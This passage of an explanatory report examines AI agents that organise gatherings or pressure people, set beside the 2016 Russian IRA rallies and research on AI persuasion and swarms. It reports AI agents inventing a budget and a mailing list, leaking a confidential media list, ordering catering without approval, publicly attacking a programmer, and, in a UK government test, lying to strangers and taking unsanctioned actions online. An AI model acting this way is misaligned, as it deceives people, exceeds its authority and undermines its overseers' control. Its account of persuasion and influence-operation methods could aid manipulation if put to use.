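On a job platform the answer is less certain, because the worker may be self-employed or an employee of either the customer or the platform. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring business proves that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an established trade of that kind. A photographer with many clients would probably count as self-employed, but someone who takes photographs on an agent's orders all week and has no other customers might well be an employee of the agent's operator. But to claim anything, the worker has to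 find out who the operator is, which is hard to tell from a display name on RentAHuman.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU has written the most detailed rules for workers whose boss is partly a program. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires each member state to presume that a platform worker is an employee of the platform when the facts indicate control and direction. The platform can then try to prove otherwise. The rules on automated management protect self-employed platform workers too:

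- The platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or take decisions about them, and what the main criteria are. Applicants must get this information before the selection begins.
- It may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person isn't working.
- It must evaluate the effect of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.
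- Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract.
- Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks.

Luna's interviews would have broken the first of these rules. The dismissal might have been allowed, because people at the lab made the final decision. However, a reviewer who approves whatever the program recommends would meet the wording of the rules more than their purpose.

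The directive set 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put these rules into national law. A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so workers' rights against a platform depend on each country's law. If a government misses the deadline, the European Commission can take it to court, but workers there have to wait for the national law.

An agent hiring through a platform also fits the directive awkwardly. The directive covers companies that organise people's work, wherever they are based, but not sites that only display offers and requests. RentAHuman holds the money and matches people to jobs, so it might be covered if it served European workers. But when a customer's own agent picks the worker, gives the orders and judges the photograph, much of the automated management happens outside the platform's systems. A court would have to decide how far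 the platform is responsible for its customer's software.

Mona's café almost certainly falls outside the directive, because people walk in and buy coffee instead of ordering work through a website. Its baristas rely on Swedish employment law and on the EU's general data protection rules, which restrict fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Mona often messages the baristas outside working hours, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution calls a workplace "no-no" in Sweden. The AI Act classes software that selects or dismisses workers as high-risk and will require employers to tell staff before using it, but those duties don't apply until December 2027.

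## Gatherings organised by AI agents in San Francisco and Manchester

Between June 2025 and June 2026, AI agents organised two public gatherings in San Francisco and one in Manchester. Unlike Luna's staff, whom Andon Labs pays to work, the guests needed some other reason to come. People helped with all three gatherings, and guests could easily find out that the host was software.

### Resonance in Dolores Park, June 2025

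AI Village is a long-running experiment by AI Digest in which language models from several developers work on a shared goal. In mid-2025 it had four agents at a time. Each had its own computer and internet access, and they shared a group chat that any visitor could join. They worked for two hours a day, "(mostly) autonomously", according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

AI Digest let the agents choose their own goal, and they decided to write an interactive story. Staff hinted that this was a little underwhelming for a team of leading models. The agents then added a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. By 15 May they were to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

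GPT-4.1 wrote the story, "Resonance", in the first few hours. Finding a venue for the celebration was much harder. OpenAI's o3 led the search and invented a budget that the team didn't have. Over the next 26 days, the agents sent eight emails to venues. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already negotiating with one venue when it learned that the price was $7,500. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a day-by-day account written by an AI model and possibly containing errors, adds that Oakland's public library had a suitable free room. It closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays, though, and the agents had planned to start at 7 pm.

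The library didn't answer the agents' emails, so Claude Opus 4 concluded that they would have to phone. None of them could speak or hear. Sonnet asked the staff to make the call, while o3 insisted it could phone the library itself. A visitor to the chat offered to phone, then noticed that the library took bookings online.

The agents tried to open accounts with Zoom, Google Voice and two other telephone services so that they could call other venues. They had registered with Twitter and Canva, but some sites required a phone number or personal identification. Most of the agents also failed CAPTCHAs that asked them to pick out buses or parking meters, and the Claude models tended to hesitate before declaring that they were not robots. When o3 tried to put an invitation on Partiful, a website for party invitations, it got stuck at the code sent by text message. These checks are far weaker than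 a bank's. GPT-4 had offered a worker $20 to get past a CAPTCHA in 2023, whereas visitors to AI Village coached the agents through some of them for free.

After about three weeks, staff told the agents to stop looking for a venue, pick a public park and do without a permit. o3 chose Dolores Park.

Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents recorded the list in their memories as fact, and all four spent four days trying to recover it, even after several people had told them it had never existed. Because the false claim was in their shared memory, they kept acting on it long after a person would probably have dropped it. Opus finally tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and AI Digest's helpdesk.

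Real guests had trouble replying because o3 kept sharing incomplete links to the sign-up form. Visitors eventually taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Two days before the event, Opus checked the form and found eight genuine replies.

### The volunteer who ran the event

AI Digest provided someone to stream the event but told the agents to find their own host. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Meanwhile, Sonnet had asked on Twitter, where Larissa Schiavo volunteered. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of the event, Schiavo explains that she was working with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights. She was mostly curious, but also thought it useful to show that people could respond kindly to a harmless request from an AI.

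Schiavo saw the tweet on 17 June, the day before the event. Sonnet answered her offer within 15 minutes and told her where to be and what to do. When she didn't reply at once, the agents listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered sending an urgent reminder. She then wrote three emails asking for the story and instructions, not realising that the agents had gone offline. They came back online at 6 pm on the day of the event and sent the slides at 6:08. She was due in the park at 6:30.

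Schiavo went to Dolores Park without confirmation, taking a laptop and a satellite internet connection because phone reception there is poor. She read the story aloud and counted the audience's votes at three points where the plot could branch. After the first vote, the next part made no sense, so she asked for help in the chat, and the agents edited the slides while the audience waited. The agents depended on her to perform the story and to tell them what was happening.

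The agents then tried to order a cheese pizza for her, but they had no credit card. While they were trying, a running group picnicking nearby came over and offered the audience some leftover cheese pizzas, without any involvement from the agents.

AI Digest counted 23 people in the audience in its recap but about 25 in its day-by-day account, and Schiavo also puts the number at about 25. One person said they had flown in from Austin, Texas. Schiavo recalls that the audience was "mostly people I knew", including one of her bosses and her fiancé, along with other people interested in AI safety. Some may have come because of Sonnet's tweets, since its account had more than 400 followers. But Schiavo, who had joined as host only a day earlier, already knew much of the audience and probably brought some of it.

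### A rented hall and $1,000, June 2026

The agents got much more help the following year. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reproduces the 8 June message in which staff told them to organise an event at a venue in San Francisco, open to humans, and to bring "as many excited people along as possible". They had a budget of $1,000 and a week's help from Schiavo, this time as an experienced event organiser. She would spend the money at their request and could object to their plans. The rest of the account, including the figures for replies and attendance, is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which AI Digest warns may be inaccurate.

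GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 started the project, and Claude Fable 5 joined them the next day. Before Schiavo greeted them, they had combined two ideas into an evening of demonstrations and games. She offered them two venues, and they chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people. She signed the rental agreement that day. Their predecessors had searched for weeks without finding a venue, but little of the difference was due to the newer models, because Schiavo had found both venues.

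| Part of the work | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Chose between two options | Schiavo found them and signed the agreement |
| Publicity | Wrote a newsletter item and ranked journalists to contact | AI Digest sent its newsletter to readers |
| Materials | Wrote the schedule and signs, and built web pages for games | Schiavo handled printing and shopping |
| Equipment | Tested the software | Schiavo tested the microphones, projector and Wi-Fi in the room |
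| The evening | Gave a spoken welcome, took part in demonstrations and answered questions | Schiavo ran the show, and two friends agreed to help with demonstrations and games |

The agents were far more careful than those of 2025. Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the mistake reached the flyers. Fable 5 went through the plans as an imagined guest called Sam, who was shy and wouldn't ask for help. It found a game where Sam would get stuck and a sign with out-of-date times, and the team fixed both the same day. The agents also rehearsed one demonstration and finished it without a mistake in under two and a half minutes.

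The agents did worse in front of an audience. Fable 5 couldn't take part because Anthropic had suspended access to it under a US government export control directive. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was condensing its notes into memory. A delay that would hardly matter in an email exchange is very long for people waiting in a room. Schiavo had to call on Kimi twice for one line, and when Kimi fell silent again in a later demonstration, she suggested improvising.

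The agents also could not see the room properly. When an attendee called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera, Gemini identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. Toshi complained that the evening felt like a "generic AI creativity lab". Opus 4.8 replied that the agents had planned too cautiously because they were afraid of failing in public. AI Digest's summary calls part of this reply the best line of the night. However, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

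More than 70 people had replied on Partiful that they would come, but only 15 did. The agents had prepared for a much larger crowd, and the hall was nine-tenths empty. Guests sent 13 contributions, including a haiku, to a page projected on the wall.

### Gaskell's meetup in Manchester

Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, ran the team of seven agents behind the Manchester event. Three people oversaw the agents, and no research organisation backed the event. Gaskell, the agent that served as the team's public face, used the agent program OpenClaw and a model from Anthropic.

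According to the event's own page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), the free meetup took place on 1 April from 5 to 9 pm at the Motel One hotel by the Royal Exchange. Five people were to give talks or demonstrations about AI, and guests could put questions to Gaskell through an online form. The three sponsors listed were the hotel, the provider of a raffle and the employer of one of the speakers.

The page also states that Gaskell organised and coordinated the meetup "entirely". That is an exaggeration, given the six other agents and three human overseers. *The rapid rise of social gatherings conceived and enacted by LLMs* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes a Guardian reporter who attended and judged that Gaskell was not "independently capable of throwing a party". Gaskell had first emailed the reporter in mid-March, praising the reporter's earlier work and offering the meetup as material for a feature on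 relationships between humans and AI.

Other journalists got similar emails. Semafor received one and asked Gaskell whether it had offered the same "exclusive" story to anybody else, which it had. The Semafor reporter then asked for the names of the other journalists, and Gaskell refused because its media list was confidential. When the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions instead, Gaskell sent them, which included the names and some of the correspondence.

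According to the logs, another of the agents had also ordered £1,426 ($1,900) of catering without approval and lost its email access as a result. The order was nearly twice the budget of the San Francisco event in June. If the agent placed it by email, as the loss of access suggests, a card spending limit might not have stopped it, because a caterer can accept an order first and bill later. An owner who approves every payment but doesn't read the agent's emails can still end up in a contract dispute.

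Nazir told Semafor that the agents didn't distinguish between public and private conversation. He also complained that their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was small. These faults were embarrassing at a technology meetup, but they would be much more serious in the covert schemes that Krook imagines, where no helper may learn the whole plan. Gaskell gave a stranger its records after the request was simply reworded.

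Gaskell's team did better than the AI Village agents of 2025 at getting a room and speakers, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the agents. The event page credits everything to Gaskell, and Semafor doesn't separate the agents' work from their overseers' work. The page also doesn't include an attendance figure.

### What the turnout can show

The San Francisco events give four possible ratios:

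| Event | People who came | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 23 | the goal of 100 guests | 23% |
| June 2025 | 23 | 8 replies found two days before | 288% |
| June 2026 | 15 | more than 70 replies | about 21% at most |
| June 2026 | 15 | a venue for about 150 | 10% |

The 23% and the 21% are not directly comparable, because the first measures the audience against a number the agents had picked up from a suggestion on Twitter, and the second against the number of people who had said they were coming. The number of guests is directly comparable, and the better equipped agents drew eight fewer people.

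The newer agents were not necessarily worse at attracting people. They had six days to organise their event, while the agents of 2025 had almost five weeks. One event was a story in a park on a Wednesday evening, and the other was a programme of demonstrations in a hall on a Saturday night. Attending an AI's party may also have been more exciting the first time. Any of these differences could account for eight people.

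Many people who accept free invitations on Partiful don't turn up, whoever the host is, but a no-show rate of nearly four in five still seems high. AI Digest can't tell whether the agents were to blame, because it had no similar event planned by a person with the same budget, notice and publicity. Schiavo's role makes the comparison harder still, because she was a last-minute volunteer in 2025 and a full-time organiser in 2026. A poor turnout in 2026 could be due to her choices, the agents' choices or the weekend's other parties.

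The figures show that agents can take part in a project that brings people together in person. They are much weaker evidence that an agent could draw a crowd for a purpose of its own. Many guests came because the host was an AI, which the organisers had advertised. Luna had expected being an AI to put job applicants off, but at these gatherings it was the main attraction. An agent that had to hide its part in a gathering could not attract people this way, and the appeal will probably fade as such events become common.

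### Park volunteers, a company party and a false parade

AI Village's agents had also tried to gather people to clean a public park in February 2026, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, another summary by an AI model. They studied complaints about litter and chose two parks, Devoe Park in the Bronx and Dolores Park in San Francisco. Their formal requests for human helpers got no response.

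The agents did better after a woman called Alice, who posted as "bearsharktopus-dev", publicised the project on Tumblr and promised to bring a group of four. Thirteen people signed up, ten for the Bronx and three for San Francisco. One of the San Francisco volunteers mentioned an article by the agents on why parks stay dirty, so at least one person seems to have responded to the cause and not just the novelty. The agents also made an error that would have ruined the event. Until two days before it, their documents gave an address for Devoe Park that was in a different park three miles away.

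Carrigan cites this project as a clean-up in San Francisco that served a serious purpose. But the city's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, and the agents postponed the San Francisco half of the plan. The Bronx clean-up was scheduled for the Saturday, the day after AI Digest's account ends. The account records only one clean-up, which Alice did in Philadelphia on her own initiative, with before-and-after photographs.

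Companies have started to use such events as advertising. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that he had asked GPT-5.5 to plan the party for its own launch. topontiki.gr's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the model proposed 5 May, short speeches and toasts by humans, with no toast of its own. Altman promised to follow the plan, which left people to carry out the model's ideas.

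In *Our AI threw its own party*, GatherMind, a start-up that sells event planning by AI, describes a summer party for 20 guests in San Francisco as the first event that agents organised and carried out in full. The company says that its software found a gallery, negotiated the price, booked eight suppliers in 22 days and found a replacement each of the three times a photographer cancelled. A timeline in GatherMind's *Tell us your event. We run it. You just show up* includes event staff from TaskRabbit, 48 sandwiches and a DJ. If this is accurate, the software did most of what the agents of 2025 could not, including phone calls and payments.

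Nobody outside GatherMind has confirmed the story, which the company is using to find customers. Its ordinary service also relies on people more than the story suggests. According to GatherMind's *FAQ*, customers approve all bookings and payments above a limit they have set, and they sign large contracts, such as the one for the venue, in their own names. A human is on call at all hours for emergencies. The company doesn't say who approved the bookings for its own party, or what it told the guests and hired staff about the organiser. The guests were founders and others in the industry, many of whom might have come anyway to meet one another.

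A far larger crowd gathered in Dublin at Halloween 2024, unaware that AI had played any part. A website had announced a parade from 7 to 9 pm by Macnas, an Irish street theatre company. Thousands of people lined the streets, according to NDTV's *AI Just Threw A Fake Halloween Parade And Ghosted The Crowd*, but there was no parade, and the police had to ask everyone to leave. Despite the headline, no AI agent was involved. The site belonged to Nazir Ali, whose business in Pakistan earned money from advertisements on pages that ranked highly on Google. Ali said his staff had asked ChatGPT to write the article and then edited it themselves, and he called the affair a misunderstanding.

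Ali had no venue, budget or guest list, and apparently did not want to attract a crowd. His page drew thousands because people wanted to see a parade and had no reason to doubt it would happen. An agent could publish a false listing like that more easily than run a party, because it would not have to book anything or be there when the crowd arrived.

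## The Russian-run rallies of 2016 and what AI persuasion could add

In 2016, employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg, posed as American activists and used false event pages to call dozens of political rallies in US cities. Human staff did all of this work, without AI agents. It is still the best documented case of hidden organisers raising crowds from a distance, so it gives a good idea of the jobs an agent would have to take over.

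The most detailed account of the IRA's methods is the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), an indictment special counsel Robert Mueller brought while investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Its allegations have not been tried in court. The individual defendants never appeared, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against two companies accused of funding the agency. But Yevgeny Prigozhin, who controlled those companies, said in 2023 that he had founded the IRA and managed it for a long time.

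### Building an audience

The IRA had hundreds of employees, and by July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on its American project. Two employees had spent three weeks in the United States in June 2014, travelling through at least nine states to gather information. The wider programme, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016.

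The staff worked day and night shifts to match American time zones. They created Facebook and Instagram pages for both sides of American arguments, including Secured Borders for opponents of immigration and Blacktivist for supporters of Black Lives Matter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, many of these pages had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016. Managers tracked likes, comments and audience growth, and checked whether the posts sounded American. One reviewer told the person running Secured Borders to criticise Hillary Clinton more.

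IRA staff got past identity checks by using the stolen Social Security numbers and birth dates of real Americans to open accounts at a US bank and at PayPal. They also obtained fake driving licences to keep accounts open. The IRA used these accounts to pay for advertisements and for flags, buttons and banners at rallies. It also took in a little money through them by selling promotional posts on its most popular pages for $25 to $50 each.

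### From an event page to a local organiser

The IRA had a routine for rallies, which The Daily Beast's *Mueller report Russian trolls had more boots on the ground* summarises from Mueller's final report of 2019:

1. Announce the rally online.
2. Send direct messages urging Americans to attend.
3. Recruit people who respond to run the event on the ground.
4. Post pictures afterwards and pester news outlets and senior campaign officials for attention.

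The third step was necessary because nobody from the IRA could attend the rallies. Its staff posed as US-based activists who couldn't come in person, which is a believable excuse in any volunteer group. They also asked the administrators of large political groups to advertise the rallies, and sent press releases about a July 2016 rally at Trump Tower to more than 30 news outlets.

Some requests were for a single errand. On 29 May 2016, an American stood in front of the White House with a sign wishing a "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday. IRA staff had told the American that it was for their leader and funder. Prigozhin turned 55 three days later.

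The most ambitious effort in the indictment was "Florida Goes Trump", a set of rallies on 20 August 2016. In early August, the IRA wrote to Florida groups under a stolen name and claimed to have volunteers in about 25 places. Its Facebook advertisements reached more than 59,000 people in the state, and over 8,300 of them clicked. Many pro-Trump groups agreed to take part and act as local coordinators. Two days before the event, the IRA sent the Trump campaign a list of 13 confirmed locations. Its early claim about volunteers was probably exaggerated, and may have helped attract the real ones.

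The IRA paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress up as Clinton in a prison uniform. It later sent the performer money to travel to New York and do it again. By then it kept a list of more than 100 Americans it had contacted, with their political views and the tasks it had given them.

These surrogates knew what each rally was for, and most of them probably agreed with it, but they didn't know who was asking for their help or that the same office also worked for the other side. On 12 November 2016, after the election, the IRA organised one rally in New York to support Trump and another to protest against him.

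### Two rallies outside a Houston Islamic centre

The most famous IRA rallies took place in Houston on 21 May 2016. The IRA's Heart of Texas page announced a protest named "Stop Islamization of Texas" outside the Islamic Da'wah Center. The Texas Tribune reports that United Muslims of America, another IRA page, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. The two crowds confronted and insulted each other. The public learned only in late 2017 that Russians were behind both events.

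About Islam counted 10 people demonstrating against the centre and more than 50 supporting it. In November 2017, Richard Burr, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, put the cost to Russia at about $200. That is a little over $3 for each person who came, but it can't include the wages of the staff who built up the pages. Ten people was a tiny response for Heart of Texas, which had about 250,000 followers by the time Facebook removed it.

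The IRA's second page, United Muslims, may not have attracted the larger crowd. Two weeks before the rally, somebody wrote on the Heart of Texas event page that the centre needed to be blown up, and CAIR (2016), a Muslim civil rights organisation, publicly asked the FBI to investigate. Heart of Texas had also encouraged its followers to bring guns. Houstonians who wanted to defend their Muslim neighbours had good reason to turn out even if they had never seen the second page. The announcement of a hostile rally was therefore probably enough to produce both crowds, and it frightened people before anyone arrived.

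Attendance at other rallies ranged from few participants, "if any", to hundreds, according to Mueller's report, which is quoted in KUT's *Confederate rally in Houston cited in Mueller report as earliest evidence* (2019) and traces the rallies back to November 2015. Facebook told Congress that the IRA had used its pages to organise 129 events, which nearly 340,000 users noticed, according to The Day's *13 Russian suspects indicted for interference in 2016 US election*. About 62,500 of them clicked to say they would go, an average of nearly 500 per event. Facebook didn't know how many of the events had taken place.

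Poor attendance was not necessarily a failure for the IRA. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019), it wanted to sow discord as well as influence the election. In remarks quoted by Wisconsin Muslim Journal, Burr accused Russia of "exploiting existing divisions" to breed distrust. Sixty people shouting outside a mosque served the purpose of sowing discord, and so would a photograph of them. An AI agent that needed 200 people to block a particular door would have a much harder job.

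### Which jobs an agent could do

Most of the IRA's work was writing, and language models can now write convincing posts in many voices at very little cost. An operation using them wouldn't need shifts of writers or lists of American holidays. An agent could also track which posts did well, answer every follower, and keep notes on a hundred volunteers. Someone using an IRA persona spoke by phone with a member of a Florida group. An AI agent could now make such a call, since Luna hired painters by phone.

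Getting and keeping accounts would be harder. The AI Village agents of 2025 got stuck at codes sent by text message, though an operator willing to break the law could buy ready-made accounts or steal identities as the IRA did. The agents would also need to keep a secret, but Gaskell in Manchester handed its records to a journalist who asked twice. Humans leak too. Irina Kaverzina, one of the defendants, wrote to a relative in 2017 that the FBI had caught them and she was busy covering tracks with her colleagues.

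Somebody would still have to want the rally and choose its purpose. AI agents would mainly change who could afford to organise one. An organisation that can pay 80 people to impersonate Americans is usually a state or has a very rich backer. If a handful of people with AI agents could do the same work, many smaller groups could try it.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Agents might also be better than the IRA's staff at convincing people. The strongest evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell listeners which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

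| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced, against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their results did not improve significantly.

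The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to short messages at human speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true, and listeners were very bad at noticing false ones. A dishonest operator could take advantage of this by letting the model make up claims.

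In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 talked to 1,528 of them, and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years talked to 1,019. Another 341 had a neutral conversation. Compared with that group, the AI increased average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large.

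Most of that difference came from people giving larger amounts. The share who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. This smaller difference matters more to an organiser who needs people to attend a rally, because an enthusiastic supporter still counts as one person. The canvassers were also texting strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better in speech or face to face.

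The effects had faded by September 2026, when the researchers invited all the listeners back. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Giving, signing and turning up

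Donating £1 is about as easy as a consequential act can be. The listeners had just received the money, and they gave it away on the same screen minutes after the conversation. Someone who agrees to attend a rally on Saturday has several days to forget or change their mind, and then has to travel. Timing also matters much more for a rally, because people have to be there together, while a charity can add up donations made on different days.

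An earlier study by some of the same researchers comes closer to political action (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). It had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

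Across the different models and prompts, the researchers found no significant correlation between how much the conversations changed opinions and how many signatures they produced. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. A strategy that used "implementation intentions", which are specific plans for when, where and how to do something, got more signatures. A rally organiser would naturally ask people for such plans.

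Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. The IRA had also relied on people who already agreed, writing to Trump supporters about Trump rallies and to opponents of Islam about an Islamic centre. An agent copying its method would need to find such people and give them a date, a place and a reason to think others would come, but it would not need to change many opinions.

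Requests that took more effort produced a weaker response. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise extra money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. A conversation with the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, about child poverty. Clicking is a poor proxy for attending a rally, but the result is a reason not to assume that a 20-point gain in signatures means an equal gain in attendance.

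Studies of elections are a better comparison, since voting often requires people to go somewhere by a deadline. In *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*, Vote Forward, a group whose volunteers write letters to voters, found that one type of letter raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points. The effect of another type was too small to interpret. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested an AI chatbot that informs voters and found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted.

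Messages from friends can have a much larger effect. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* estimates that texts from friends before the 2018 US elections raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, though the true figure could be as low as 1.2. An agent posing as a stranger can gain this advantage through the people it recruits, so one well-connected recruit may help it more than thousands of persuasive messages. A Texas activist who had been corresponding with an IRA persona promised to pass the Florida invitation on to friends online, and Schiavo knew most of the audience in Dolores Park.

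### The argument about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, predict that AI will remove many of the limits that held back the IRA. Their article appeared in the journal Science in 2026, and its 22 authors include Nick Bostrom. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying what they write
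- adapt to people's reactions as they happen
- need little human supervision
- can operate on several platforms

A swarm of AI agents could join many communities, learn how each one talks and make an opinion look more common than it is. People tend to adjust their views to those of their peers, so an opinion that only seems to be the majority view might gradually become it. The swarm could also test thousands of messages and keep the best. Schroeder and colleagues think that such agents could push people into action, perhaps by working at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins.

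They present these harms as possibilities and also cite contrary evidence. In the IRA's Twitter campaign of 2016, one percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour. They may be right, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that most people never saw the posts and those who did mostly agreed with them already.

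Sceptics had already made this argument in 2023, when Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier wrote in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that there was already far more misinformation than people wanted to read, so making it easier to produce would change little. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messages vary much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Their own participants were paid and spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which is more time than most people would give a stranger's political messages.

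This is a strong objection to the claim that swarms will change national opinion, but it applies less well to rallies. If only 0.04% of a page's 250,000 followers turned up, they would make a respectable demonstration of a hundred people. A campaign could draw that crowd without measurably changing average opinion.

The swarm's ability to test messages would also help less with a rally. An agent learns within minutes whether a post attracted clicks, but it can't count a rally's attendance until the day, and perhaps only from a photograph, so it can't run thousands of trials. It would probably tailor its messages to get clicks or promises to attend, which are poor guides to attendance. More than 70 people accepted for AI Village's event in June 2026, and 15 came.

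Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for accounts whose activity is too well coordinated to be natural. They admit that real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so such a system could flag genuine activists. Local organisers can protect themselves more simply by asking to meet someone from the group before agreeing to help. That would have exposed the IRA's personas, and it would also expose an AI agent unless the agent hired someone to attend.

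### Chatbots that text voters

Political campaigns already use AI to talk to voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts and the company Convos used a chatbot to text voters on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the chatbot targeted undecided voters and introduced itself as a virtual assistant. This was otherwise a conventional election campaign, in which people chose the candidate, paid for the campaign and picked the audience.

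KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the chatbot messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. About one in a hundred of those voters talked to it. Even if each conversation had raised the voter's chance of turning out by 8.3 percentage points, the estimated effect of texts between friends, the campaign would have gained about 830 voters. Taylor won by a large margin, but no published comparison shows whether the chatbot helped.

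Another vendor, Vector Political, claims more interest. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, one of its partners said that 5–10% of people reply and that some talk to the agent for hours. The same partner reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages, again about one in a hundred. Both claims could be right if people received several messages each or if many replies were too short to count as conversations.

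Hackenburg and colleagues also mention reports of covert influence operations that use AI to talk with the public. No public evidence links such an operation to a crowd on the street in 2025 or 2026. The documented attempts by AI agents to gather people, such as those in San Francisco and Manchester, were open about the use of AI.

### Followers of chatbot personas

An agent might not need to persuade strangers if people had already become attached to it. In "The Rise of Parasitic AI", an essay published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, Adele Lopez described users who posted messages online on behalf of chatbot personas they had come to see as companions or conscious beings. Some posts called for AI rights, and others contained text that readers could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar persona. If Lopez is right, these users were unpaid surrogates who helped the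 personas spread, whether or not the model had anything like a goal.

The essay gives little idea of how common this is. Lopez found the cases by reading public posts, which favours the strangest and most talkative users, and one enthusiast can run several accounts. The posts rarely include the full private conversation, so a reader can't tell whether the persona proposed the campaign or the user asked for it. Some users may simply have enjoyed the role play. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even several thousand genuine cases would be a very small fraction of users.

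Attachment to a model can lead people to act together. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained online that the company restored it for paying customers within days. There is no sign that the model organised the complaints. In the persuasion experiments, influence faded over time. Repeated conversations with a persona might prevent this, though Hackenburg and colleagues list that as a question for future research. The followers in Lopez's essay mostly did things they could do from home in a few minutes, such as posting on Reddit, which is much less than the IRA got from the person who built its cage.

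## Agents that put pressure on people without being told to

The founders of Andon Labs wanted Luna to hire staff, and AI Digest told its agents to bring guests. In February 2026, however, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, apparently without instructions. In July, an agent in a British government test lied to strangers and pressed one of them for a favour, although nobody had asked it to contact anyone. In both cases, a person set the goal and the agent chose the method. The strongest version of the forecast involves an agent with no operator.

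### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in one of its hacking exercises began to act against real people and organisations. Each agent had to find protected data on a simulated company network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, to measure the most that a model could do.

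AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity customers, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

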